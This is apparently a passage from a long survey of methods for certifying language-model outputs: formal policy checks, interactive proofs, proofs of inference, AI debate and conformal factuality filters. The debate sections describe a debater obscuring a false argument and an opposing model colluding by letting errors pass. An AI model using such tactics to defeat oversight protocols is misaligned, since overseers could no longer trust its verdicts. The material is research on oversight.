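The answer in this example now tells the patient how often to take a drug without naming the drug. A rule that the frequency may appear only with the drug would prevent this. But the certificate requires every part of an acceptable answer to be acceptable too, and this rule breaks that requirement because it allows the frequency with the drug but not on its own.

In the apixaban case, the system removes the false claim about kidney function, then tells the doctor that this patient needs a lower dose or another drug. This advice is useful, but it is a new claim. Deleting parts of the original answer can't produce it, so it would need its own certificate.

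### Checking answers against written rules

Company policies are easier to formalise than most prose because they consist largely of conditions and consequences. Amazon's cloud division sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that compares a chatbot's answers with such a policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) presents the method, as does a later version with the same title by An, Bayless and colleagues.

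A language model first reads the policy in pieces. It defines variables, such as whether it is low season, and writes rules, such as "if it is low season, the admission fee is 75% of the basic fee". A program then combines the results and merges variables that mean the same thing. The company's experts can read the rules in a simple form of English, correct them and try them on test cases.

To check an answer, three language models independently translate it into premises and a conclusion. If the translations agree in meaning, an automatic solver determines whether the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises. The service reports the answer as valid if the conclusion follows, invalid if the rules contradict it, and "satisfiable" if the rules leave it open. If the translations disagree, the service reports the disagreement instead.

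In one of the paper's examples, a park charges $37.50 in low season. Seniors get a 40% discount but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies to the total. A senior pays (0.6 × 37.50 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75, and a chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that they don't have enough.

But the policy also lets visitors who accept a smaller discount of 25% pay up to half the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents each and count as a dollar. The fee is then 0.75 × 37.50 + 10 = $38.125. A visitor can buy 15 credits for $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash, for a total of $32.125, or $35.34 with tax. The solver found this option, whereas Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both judged the chatbot's answer to be correct.

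The service labelled the answer satisfiable, since the senior can enter with credits but not without them. Strictly, the answer is wrong, because the question was whether there was any way to get in. The translation left out this part of the question, but the service still correctly withheld approval.

### What "99% soundness" means

Both versions of the paper report a soundness of more than 99%. Soundness here means the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, rather than a guarantee. Decisions in which the service approved nothing count toward that share, so a service that never approved any answer would score 100%.

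An and colleagues tested the service on 563 answers, three times each, for a total of 1,689 decisions. It gave 179 approvals, ten of them wrongly. The reported 99.4% counts those ten errors as a share of all 1,689 decisions, or 0.6%. As a share of approvals, the error rate is 5.6%, which is the figure that someone who has just received an approval needs. The answer was correct in 1,131 of the decisions, and the service approved only 169 of these.

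| Method | Correct answers approved | Approvals that were wrong | Reported soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 14.9% | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 28.0% | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judgements agree | 32.4% | 7.6% | 98.2% |
| One language-model judge with extended reasoning | 55.0% | 7.3% | 97.1% |

The service's approvals were only slightly more reliable than a language model's, but the language model approved up to almost four times as many correct answers. The service's main advantage is that it also supplies the rules behind a verdict or a case in which the answer fails, and a person or another program can check these.

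The share of wrong approvals also depends on how often the chatbot is right. The service approved 14.9% of the correct answers and 1.8% of the others. If those rates stayed the same, about 0.6% of approvals would be wrong for a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, and about 11% for one that is right half the time.

Nobody had reviewed the formal policies in this test. In a smaller test, on an airline's refund policy, reviewers spent several hours correcting the rules. Before the corrections, the service approved 13 of 62 answers, two of them wrongly. Afterwards it approved 20, none wrongly, though the reviewers had used some of the same test questions while correcting the rules. They also found ambiguities in the airline's policy. For example, it offers a refund if a flight is at least five hours late, but doesn't make clear whether that includes passengers who took the flight anyway. Settling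 such questions before launching a chatbot helps a company even if the service never approves an answer.

A chatbot can also use the service's feedback to revise its answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. On the larger test, the share rose only from 10.5% to 19.2%. Nearly all the researchers work for Amazon, and the company hasn't released the modified set of questions. Most of the wrong answers in that set came from altering correct ones by fixed rules, so they may differ from the mistakes chatbots make.

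### Claims made in public

Fact-checkers deal with claims that nobody wrote with a rulebook in mind, and formal methods have made less progress there. Of the 121 works in the survey by Kekatos and colleagues, only 30 apply such methods directly to fact-checking and related problems. Another 57 present methods from other fields that might be useful. The survey compares the guarantees these methods offer and how each can hold but still be useless:

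| What the method supplies | What it guarantees | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | The claim follows from the evidence | The formal statement means something else |
| An example or counterexample | A case of a certain kind exists | It exists in the formal model but not in the world |
| A guarantee for a set of changes | No change in the set affects a detector's verdict | People who manipulate content make other changes |
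| A bound on a probability | An event is no more likely than stated | The model doesn't match real behaviour |
| A monitor's report | The system behaved correctly in one run | The monitor didn't record the part that went wrong |

Kekatos and colleagues call a proof of a mistranslated claim "a confidently wrong certificate". They consider it worse than no certificate, because it survives scrutiny that a verdict without a proof wouldn't. The third failure in the table is common in propaganda. When someone presents a genuine photograph as a picture of a different event, a guarantee about altered images doesn't apply, because the photograph is unaltered.

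Such methods do best on claims about numbers. VeriFin, which checks financial claims against official filings, accepted none of 600 false claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92 of them.

The survey divides a professional fact-checker's work into nine stages, from monitoring public debate to acting on the result. Four of them lack something a formal method needs. None of the works specifies how to put a claim into checkable form or how to correct a published verdict when new evidence appears. Programs already match new claims with ones fact-checkers have handled and write justifications for verdicts, but there is no agreed test of when a match or a justification is correct. Kekatos and colleagues propose that the evidence the system used should logically imply the published justification.

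Even that wouldn't be enough if the system had missed a document that refutes the claim, so they suggest that a system should guarantee it considered every relevant document in a named collection up to a certain date. Such a guarantee resembles Zhang's record of missing rows and is feasible for a collection of court judgments but not for the whole web. They also acknowledge that a claim can be true, follow from the evidence and still mislead, because readers infer more than it states, which a proof of the claim doesn't prevent.

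### Certificates and citations

The usual alternative to a certificate is a citation, but the reader then has to open the source, find the passage and decide whether it supports the claim, and many won't. Jülich cites an experiment with political search queries in which cues such as cited sources didn't make people significantly more likely to check an answer. A program can check every certificate without relying on readers to do so.

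Formal certificates are a clear improvement for figures and well-defined rules. PCN would catch a misquoted growth rate with almost no extra work, and the rules for a table or a refund policy can be used to check thousands of answers after one careful review. The improvement is much smaller for ordinary prose, where the check still depends on a language model's assessment of whether a passage supports a claim. There, a link to the exact passage may be as useful to the reader as a formal proof about the model's scores.

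People who read a source can also notice errors that proof checkers don't test for. One of Ren's altered tables gave Italy's economic output as $50. A proof from that table is as valid as any other, but anyone who opened the table would see that something was wrong. So a certificate should come with links to the entries or passages it uses. Examining a table once takes far less work than following 1,000 citations to it, but any error that the examination misses can affect all 1,000 answers that depend on the table.

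## Checking a long computation or argument at a few points

A proof checker such as Lean's kernel reads a certificate from beginning to end, so longer proofs take longer to check. A checker that makes random choices can do much less work if a tiny chance of error is acceptable. In an *interactive proof*, a checker with little computing power sends unpredictable questions to a *prover* with plenty of it. Soundness now means that, whatever the prover does, the checker accepts a false statement with at most some small probability.

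### One random point instead of every entry

The *sum-check protocol* lets a checker confirm the sum of a huge table by computing a single value. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced it, according to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation.

The following example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and keeps only the remainder after division by 101, so 60 + 60 = 19. Because 101 is prime, it is also possible to divide by any of these numbers except 0, which makes them a *field*. Take the polynomial

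f(x, y) = x + 2xy + 3y

When x and y are each 0 or 1, the values of f are f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = 1, f(0, 1) = 3 and f(1, 1) = 6. The prover claims that these values add up to 10.

1. The prover sends f(x, 0) + f(x, 1), which simplifies to 4x + 3. The checker confirms that the values of this line at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 7, add up to 10.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 5, and calculates 4 × 5 + 3 = 23. The prover now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 23.
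3. The prover sends f(5, y), which is 5 + 13y. The values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 18, which add up to 23.
4. The checker picks a random y, say 7, and calculates 5 + 13 × 7 = 96. It then works out f(5, 7) = 5 + 70 + 21 = 96 for itself and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims instead that the total is 11. It has to begin with a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, such as 5x + 3, so it can't send the true line. Two different lines agree at no more than one point, which for these two is x = 0. If the checker picks 0, the prover can answer truthfully from then on, and the checker will accept the false total. If the checker picks 5, the prover has to defend another false total, 28 instead of 23. It needs a second false line, such as 5 + 18y, which also agrees with the true one at no more than one point. At y = 7 the false line gives 131, or 30 modulo 101, which isn't the true value, so the checker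 rejects. Each of the checker's two picks has at most a 1 in 101 chance of landing where the false and true lines agree, so the checker accepts a false total with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%.

The checker must not reveal its choices early. If the prover knew that x would be 5, it could send 60x + 26. This line gives the false total of 11 but the true value, 23, at x = 5, so every later check would succeed.

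The checker must also reject any first message that isn't a straight line. A polynomial with powers up to x^100 can match any choice of values at all 101 points, so a prover could send one that has the wrong total but differs from 4x + 3 only at x = 0. The checker would catch it only by picking 0. In general, with n variables and no power above d, the checker accepts a false total with probability at most n × d divided by the size of the field. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) presents a machine-checked proof of a bound of this form.

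A table of four numbers is easier to add up directly. With 40 variables, the table has about 1.1 trillion entries, but the checker reads only 40 short polynomials and calculates f once. In a field of 101 elements, the upper bound on the chance of accepting a false total would be 40/101, so practical systems use much larger fields.

### From a table to a whole computation

The polynomial f is the only one without squares or higher powers that takes the values 0, 1, 3 and 6 at the four points. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) calls such a polynomial the *multilinear extension* of a table. The extension makes small errors easy to find. If someone changes the last entry from 6 to 7, the polynomial becomes x + 3xy + 3y, which differs from f wherever neither x nor y is 0. Checking one random point therefore reveals the change 98% of the time, while checking one random entry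 of the original table reveals it only 25% of the time.

To check a computation this way, the prover has to express it as a sum. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, translates logical statements into polynomials that equal 0 if the statement is true and are positive otherwise. The equation s = t becomes (s − t)², "P and Q" becomes the sum of the two polynomials, and "P or Q" becomes their product. To certify that 2² = 4, for example, the prover writes a table with entries for 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2, and 2² = 4, where each entry after the first points to the one before it. Each entry must either be the starting case or equal twice the value it points to. Even in a computation with a trillion steps, the squared errors of all entries add up to 0 only if every step is right.

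In a finite field, errors can cancel when added, even if they are squared first. For example, 1² + 10² = 101, which leaves remainder 0 after division by 101. Practical systems therefore multiply each step's error by a random weight before adding, so that errors are unlikely to cancel.

The checker can't evaluate a polynomial that depends on a trillion steps it has never seen, so the prover *commits* to the whole record by publishing a short fingerprint of it, which makes later changes detectable. The prover then proves that the requested value matches the fingerprint. A prover can also replace the conversation with a certificate that anyone can check later. It derives each "random" number from a fingerprint of everything it has sent so far, so changing a message also changes the number that follows. A cheating prover could still try many messages until one gives a number that lets a false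 claim pass, so the chance of any one attempt succeeding has to be extremely small.

The *PCP theorem* (for "probabilistically checkable proof") shows that any proof a program can check quickly can be rewritten in a longer but still manageable form, from which a checker reads only three randomly chosen bits. If the statement is true and the prover has rewritten the proof correctly, the checker accepts. If the statement is false, the checker rejects with at least a fixed probability, whatever the prover has written and however long it is. If that probability is 40%, repeating the check 100 times, which means reading 300 bits, gives a false statement less than one chance in 10^22 of being accepted. The original proof of the theorem used the sum-check protocol.

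The special encoding is essential because it spreads every error over much of the text. If an ordinary proof of a million lines has one false line, checking three random lines will find it only three times in a million. The theorem therefore doesn't justify checking a legal brief or a model's written reasoning by sampling a few sentences. The prover also needs a complete formal proof before it can encode anything.

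### Proving which model gave an answer

A provider can publish a commitment to a language model's weights, then use these methods to prove that the committed model produced a given output from a given prompt. This would expose a provider that secretly used a cheaper model. A *zero-knowledge* proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, so the provider can keep its weights secret.

The computing resources needed for such proofs have fallen quickly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compares a new system of the same name with zkLLM, from 2024, and FlashProve, which Anthropic developed at about the same time as Sable.

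| System | Parameters in the model | Tokens processed | Time to prove | Keeps weights secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 | 223 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | No |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 16,384 | 397.5 seconds | No |

The times aren't directly comparable because the systems ran on different types of graphics processors. FlashProve also proves only one token of output per prompt by default, whereas Sable proves every token of the reply.

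Sable's proof for the 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents and takes 50 times as long to generate as the reply does with Solberg's own software, or about 90 times as long as the reply does with a faster standard setup. The proof is 135 megabytes, and an ordinary processor core checks it in 19 seconds. Because it isn't zero-knowledge, about 19,000 such proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve's proofs are about 19 megabytes per request. Its protocol has a soundness proof in Lean, but the programs that implement it have only been tested.

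Both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary inference rounds fractions, and the result can depend on the order in which the processor does the operations, so there is no single correct result to prove. The replacement changes some of the model's choices. On a standard test text, Sable's version of the 32.5-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The provider has to serve this version to users, because the proof doesn't cover the original.

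In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove replies from models as providers normally run them. The largest complete demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds.

Another risk is that equations can hold in a field even when the calculation is wrong for whole numbers. For example, 60 + 60 = 19 holds modulo 101. Solberg's field has about 2.1 billion elements, and some sums inside a language model come close to that limit. The system must therefore also prove bounds on the numbers at every step, and one missing bound could let a provider substitute a different computation.

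Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider commits to its record and then proves only a random sample of the model's layers, which made a test with a 70-billion-parameter model possible. If a provider falsified one of 80 layers and the checker tested eight, the checker would catch the error only 10% of the time, because no encoding spreads the error across the layers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a 7-billion-parameter model's run in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. It relies on the statistical assumption that a different computation would produce measurably different internal values.

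### Origin and correctness

A proof of this kind shows that a computation took place, not that its output is true. If a model answers that 8053 is composite, when it is actually prime, the provider can still prove that the model gave this answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) calls such evidence a "proof of inference" and distinguishes it from a proof that the output is correct. A proof of inference can still help someone judge the answer if researchers have measured how often the model is wrong, because it confirms that the answer came from the model they measured.

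Digital signatures establish even less. In an example from the blogger vrypan, Alice sends Bob an AI-written security review with a signed record of the model, the input, the output and the time. The signature shows that a trusted authority vouches for this record, but Bob still has to trust that the authority ran the model.

Such records are useful for settling disputes. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose that whoever acts on an AI system's output should first commit the question, the specification, the output, a formal proof and the checker's version to a public ledger that nobody can edit. An auditor can later establish what the user relied on and when. The paper explicitly does not guarantee that the input is authentic or that the specification is correct.

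A cryptographic proof establishes more if the computation it covers is the run of a proof checker. It then shows that the checker accepted a certificate for a formal statement, so the statement is true if the checker is sound. The recipient doesn't need the certificate itself, which could be millions of lines long, and a zero-knowledge version would let someone prove that they have a proof of a theorem without revealing it. Gabbay proposes similar certificates for AI agents. Before taking an action such as paying an invoice, an agent would have to prove that it complies with a formal policy. These methods add cryptographic assumptions and the translation into polynomials to what must be trusted.

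### Models that learn to prove their answers

A model can also learn to convince a checker that its answer is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), by Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum, calls a model *self-proving* if it does this for most questions of a given kind. The definition has two parts:

- The checker is sound. For every question and every wrong answer, no prover can make it accept with more than a small probability.
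- For a question drawn at random from a given distribution, the model is likely both to give the right answer and to convince the checker.

The paper proposes two training methods. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates recorded conversations in which an honest prover convinced the checker. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model talks to the checker itself and learns from the conversations in which it convinces the checker, so it has to succeed occasionally before it can improve.

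In their experiment, a small language model with 6.7 million parameters had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. To prove an answer, the model had to supply the witness that Euclid's method produces, such as the 7 and the −3 in 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071.

| Training | Right answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
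| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

Including the intermediate steps of the calculation in the training data accounted for most of the improvement. Learning to prove answers made the model slightly less accurate, but the proofs let users tell which answers are certainly right. About 97% of the unproved answers were still right after plain transcript learning, compared with about 58% after training with intermediate steps.

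The title of the published version, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025), refers to the two parts of the definition, soundness in the worst case and success on average. The researchers can prove that the checker is sound for every input before any training begins. Nobody can prove the trained model's success rate in the same way, so they measure it on a sample of questions. If a user asked only questions that the model finds hard, perhaps about 20-digit numbers, the model might never find a valid proof, but the checker still wouldn't accept a wrong answer.

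This separation depends on a checker that someone has designed and analysed. *Neural Interactive Proofs* also trains the checker, so its soundness has to be learned too and may fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies human checkers, who sometimes make mistakes, and separately bounds the probability of accepting a false claim and the probability of verifying a true one.

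### Debating one disputed step

Sum-check and the PCP theorem apply to computations with an exact mathematical definition. A contract or a review of medical studies depends at many points on human judgement, which can't be written as a polynomial. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras write in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the main theorems about interactive proofs become false if a computation may consult human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover protocols for such computations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead use *debate*, which Irving and two others proposed in 2018. In a debate, AI system A argues for an answer, AI system B argues against it, and a human judge decides.

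In the simplest version, A writes out every step of its reasoning, B points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If A's conclusion is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest B can find it by redoing the work. If A is honest, every step is right, so any objection fails. The judge can look up the lines relevant to the disputed step without reading the whole argument, by questioning separate copies of the debaters that can't coordinate their answers.

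The theorem for this version covers any computation that takes T steps, some of which require human judgement. The number of judgements the judge needs doesn't grow with T, and an honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T. The honest debater always wins, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

People often disagree, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose A is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one because its method is flawed. A has to estimate how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If B objects, the judge asks several people and compares their answers with the estimate.

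This lets A spread an error thinly. A could shade each of 1,000 estimates by a tenth of a percentage point, which no judge would notice, but together the changes could reverse the conclusion. The theorem therefore assumes that if every judgement's probability changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times that amount. The number of judgements needed grows with K², so the method saves nothing if K is large. Even for K = 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million opinions on the disputed step, though the constants in such proofs are usually far from the best possible. The researchers also formalised this theorem in Lean, with somewhat different constants.

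Both versions assume that people could check the whole argument step by step, given enough time, and that the debaters can accurately predict human judgements. The judge must also be reliable on the step in dispute.

The guarantee also requires an honest and capable opponent, whereas a sum-check protects its user even if every other program involved is dishonest. After training, the proposed system runs without human judges and accepts A's answer unless B objects. B's silence does not show that the answer is correct if B misses the same errors as A or has learned to let A's errors pass.

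### Flaws that neither side can find

Writing out every step can be impractical, so the original debate proposal was recursive. Debater A splits its claim into parts, debater B picks one to challenge, and they repeat this on the challenged part until a person can judge what remains. An argument with a million steps takes only about 20 rounds if each round halves it.

This version has a weakness called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose A falsely claims that a number with several hundred digits is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor. B can run a fast test that shows the number is composite, so it knows at least one of these assertions is false. But it can't tell which one without finding a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If B picks the wrong range, A wins the debate. Researchers also saw such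 arguments in debate experiments in 2020.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes B's task from finding the flaw to estimating the probability that each part is true. A then picks a part and says whether B's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If A is right about the direction, it earns points in proportion to B's error. In the example, B can give each of the ten assertions a 90% chance of being true. A doesn't know where the factors are either, so it will probably pick a range without one, where B's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error falls to about 1 percentage point, so A earns almost nothing from its obscure argument.

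The theorem links A's reward to how often it is right. It uses a number ρ that describes how fragile an argument is. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. With d rounds of splitting, an honest A that can answer every question about its parts earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever B does. Against any strategy of A, there is a B that keeps A's average reward to at most

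(share of A's answers that are right) ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that B can shrink by doing more computing. For ρ = 4 and three rounds, an honest A earns at least 1/256. If A averages 90% of that amount against such a B and η is negligible, at least 90% of its answers are right. Like the success rate of a self-proving model, this is an average over many questions. It doesn't certify a particular answer.

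Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate ρ with the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds did, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ = 4. An ordinary proof that needs all of its q parts is more fragile. One error in a random part ruins the conclusion, even though each part had only a 1/q chance of being wrong, so ρ = q. B can then defeat a correct proof by expressing a little doubt about every part, unless B estimates the probabilities extremely precisely.

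By design, the protocol rejects such fragile arguments when it can't distinguish true ones from false ones. Its guarantee against false claims doesn't depend on ρ in this way, but a true claim may fail if A doesn't find a less fragile argument. The first version of the paper defined fragility incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are listed as authors on the July 2026 version.

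Debate could also take too much computing. The bound on B's work contains the factor 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten parts, and it grows with 1/η². For a proof that needs every part, η must be so small that the bound grows with the square of the proof's length, which is more work than checking every step. Trained models may need less computing than the bound, but debate is likely to save the most work for conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence. If one wrong step would ruin an argument and its steps can be formalised, a proof checker takes less computing and is more reliable.

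## Bounding the error rate over many claims

Nobody can prove or otherwise certify most of the individual claims a language model makes about people, medicine or history. Statistical methods can still bound how often the model is wrong over many answers if someone has checked a sample.

### Setting a threshold on labelled answers

*Conformal prediction* uses examples with known answers to give the output of any model, however unreliable, a stated error rate. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies it to factual claims. A language model splits an answer into separate claims, and each claim gets a score for how likely it is to be true. One way to score a claim is to have the model answer the same question five more times and count how many of the new answers contain the claim. A program then drops every claim that scores below a threshold,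 and the model combines the rest into a text.

People set the threshold using answers whose claims they have labelled true or false. Suppose one of these answers states that Abraham Lincoln was the 16th US president (score 0.95), that he led the country through the Civil War (0.9) and that he was born in Idaho (0.4). Only the last claim is false, so the lowest safe threshold for this answer is just above 0.4. If the false claim had scored 0.92, the lowest safe threshold would be just above 0.92, which would also remove the true claim about the Civil War. Every answer has a safe threshold, because a high enough threshold removes every claim and an empty answer contains no false ones.

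With n labelled answers and a permitted failure rate α, the rule is to take the k-th smallest of their safe thresholds, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 labelled answers and a permitted failure rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the system applies the 90th smallest safe threshold to every new answer.

A new answer also has a safe threshold, but it is unknown. The method assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that all possible orders of the 100 answers are equally likely, as they are when all 100 are drawn at random from the same source. The new answer's safe threshold is then equally likely to be in any position when the 100 safe thresholds are sorted. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the system's threshold is high enough and every claim that remains is true.

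The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but with random scores the system would have to delete most of the text to meet it. The theorems about learning to detect false output don't apply to this method, because it uses labelled false examples and guarantees only an average. But k can't exceed n, so a failure rate of 10% requires at least 9 labelled answers, 1% at least 99, and 0.1% at least 999.

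### What the 10% means

After filtering, a new answer drawn the same way as the labelled ones is guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance of containing a false claim. Among 1,000 new answers, about 100 may still contain a false claim, and the method doesn't identify which ones. A program can recompute the threshold from the labelled answers, so the result is a kind of certificate. Kekatos and colleagues include conformal prediction in their survey only as a boundary case of formal methods.

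"False" here means that whoever labelled the examples would call the claim false. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers for each of their three datasets themselves, because they had found extensive errors in crowd-workers' labels. Later studies use thousands of answers and mostly leave the labelling to language models. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the removal of the claim "open-source" from a description of the program Visual Studio Code as a success. Labelling that claim false is debatable, because Microsoft publishes the source code under an open licence but distributes the finished program under a different one.

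The 10% is also an average over the possible sets of labelled answers. With 99 labelled answers, the true failure rate of a particular threshold typically differs from 10% by about 3 percentage points, so a system could easily get 130 answers in 1,000 wrong. With 1,000 labelled answers, the typical difference is about 1 point.

Empty answers count as successes, so the failure rate can mislead in the same way as the 99% soundness of Amazon's service. If the filter empties 500 of 1,000 answers and 100 of the other 500 contain a false claim, the failure rate is 10% overall but 20% among the non-empty answers.

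### Averages over topics

A guarantee of this kind is *marginal*, meaning it holds on average over all the questions people ask. A *conditional* guarantee would hold for each kind of question separately. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are about famous people and 100 about obscure ones. A filter that was right about every famous person and wrong about every obscure one would still meet a 90% target.

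Real differences are smaller but substantial. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied Mohri and Hashimoto's method to biographies, with a target of 80% containing no false claims after filtering. The method achieved this for 85% of the biographies of people with frequently viewed Wikipedia pages, but only 74% for people with rarely viewed pages. Ye, Pan and Li (2026) point out in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* that a single threshold can also be needlessly strict for easy questions.

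*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) cites earlier results showing that no method can give an exact guarantee for every possible question without strong assumptions or useless output. A set of labelled answers seldom contains the exact question a user asks. A guarantee is possible for groups chosen in advance, such as medical fields. Noh and colleagues sorted the labelled answers into groups and set a threshold for each, which brought most groups close to the target. Each group needs enough labelled answers of its own, and groups not chosen in advance have no guarantee.

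### When the questions or the model change

Exchangeability fails if people start asking about other topics after the labelling. Hu and colleagues simulated this by varying the mix of medical questions, and of biographies, over 2,000 steps. To correct for it, they estimated how much more common each kind of question had become and weighted labelled answers of that kind accordingly when setting the threshold. Noh and colleagues set thresholds on easy medical questions, tested them on hard ones, and then made a similar correction to their own method. All the tests below had a target of 90%.

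| Test | Answers without false claims | The same after reweighting | Claims kept | The same after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, medical questions | 81–83% | 89–90% | 91% | 71–72% |
| Hu and colleagues, biographies | 88% | 90% | 78% | 75% |
| Noh and colleagues, harder medical questions | 82–88% | 89–94% | 39–57% | 27–38% |

Reweighting needs no new labels, but it assumes that the mix of questions changes while the model's error rate on each kind of question stays the same. A newly approved drug could break that assumption. The correction also takes time. In a test with prompts from real users, Hu and colleagues' system fell short of the target for the first 50 steps and came close only after about 150.

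Changes to the model can also invalidate the threshold, even if the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models after changes in their temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, and in how precisely the computer stores their weights. It found that either change can invalidate the threshold. Tests run with the same settings as the labelling therefore substantially overstate how reliable a system will be after its settings change.

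The guarantee can fail even when the model has a reliable source. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a reference text that contained what they needed to answer each question. When the researchers set the threshold on labelled answers from GPT-4 and applied it to another model's answers, the share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics.

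They also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the answers with plausible false ones written by a language model. The share of answers without false claims dropped sharply. Adding enough such claims to the labelled answers brought the share back up to the target, but the filter then removed every claim from many more answers. Adding too few left the share well below the target. This makes the method a weak defence against deliberate deception, since an attacker won't reveal how many false claims to expect. An attacker who knows which questions the model gets wrong can also ask only those, which wouldn't work against a sum-check.

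### How much of an answer is left

Mohri and Hashimoto's first results were encouraging. Filtering raised the share of GPT-4's biographies that contained no false claims from less than a third to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims. The share of answers without false claims also rose by about 15 percentage points for both questions that people had typed into Google, where filtering removed about a quarter of the claims, and mathematics problems, where it removed about a tenth.

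Later tests have often been less favourable. At a target of 90% on medical questions, Noh and colleagues found that Mohri and Hashimoto's method kept 2% of the claims, Cherian and colleagues' method kept 31%, and the method Noh and colleagues proposed kept 50%. For biographies, the figures were 1%, 11% and 25%. Mohri and Hashimoto's method keeps so few claims because each labelled answer's safe threshold depends on its highest-scoring false claim, so a single false claim with a high score raises that threshold.

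Noh and colleagues instead multiply the scores, starting with the highest, and keep adding claims until the product would fall below a threshold. If the scores are 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.7, the products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.65, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first three claims. They set this threshold using labelled answers too, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the scores being accurate probabilities.

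Results can depend more on the scores and labels than on the method, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Mohri and Hashimoto's method kept 91% of the claims on a version of the same medical benchmark, but it missed its target.

Cherian and colleagues remove fewer claims by guaranteeing a lower probability that the remaining answer contains no false claims. When GPT-3.5 answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required removing nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. Their system gives each answer its own probability. Among answers given a probability between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% should be free of false claims. Stating this probability is more honest than giving a confident answer without one, but few patients would want to rely on medical advice with a 37%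 chance of containing an error.

Deleting claims does the most damage when they depend on one another, as the steps of a calculation do. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) found in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* that filtering left many solutions to mathematics problems incomplete once the target reached 60%. A model that rewrites the remaining claims into fluent text can also introduce false ones.

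Emmenegger and colleagues' system instead generates 20 complete answers and chooses among those whose combined score passes a threshold. It can also abstain. It abstained more often than filtering did, but at high targets it produced more complete solutions. On biographies, its answers were slightly more likely to contain a false claim than the filtered ones. Abstaining is often better than giving an incomplete calculation, but a biography with some claims removed may still tell readers all they need.

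### Auditing a random sample

If the claims already exist, a random audit is simpler. Suppose a system has produced 10,000 claims, and an auditor picks 300 at random, checks them carefully and finds no errors. If 1% or more of the claims were false, the chance of finding no errors would be at most 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The auditor can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the claims are false, but up to 99 of them still could be.

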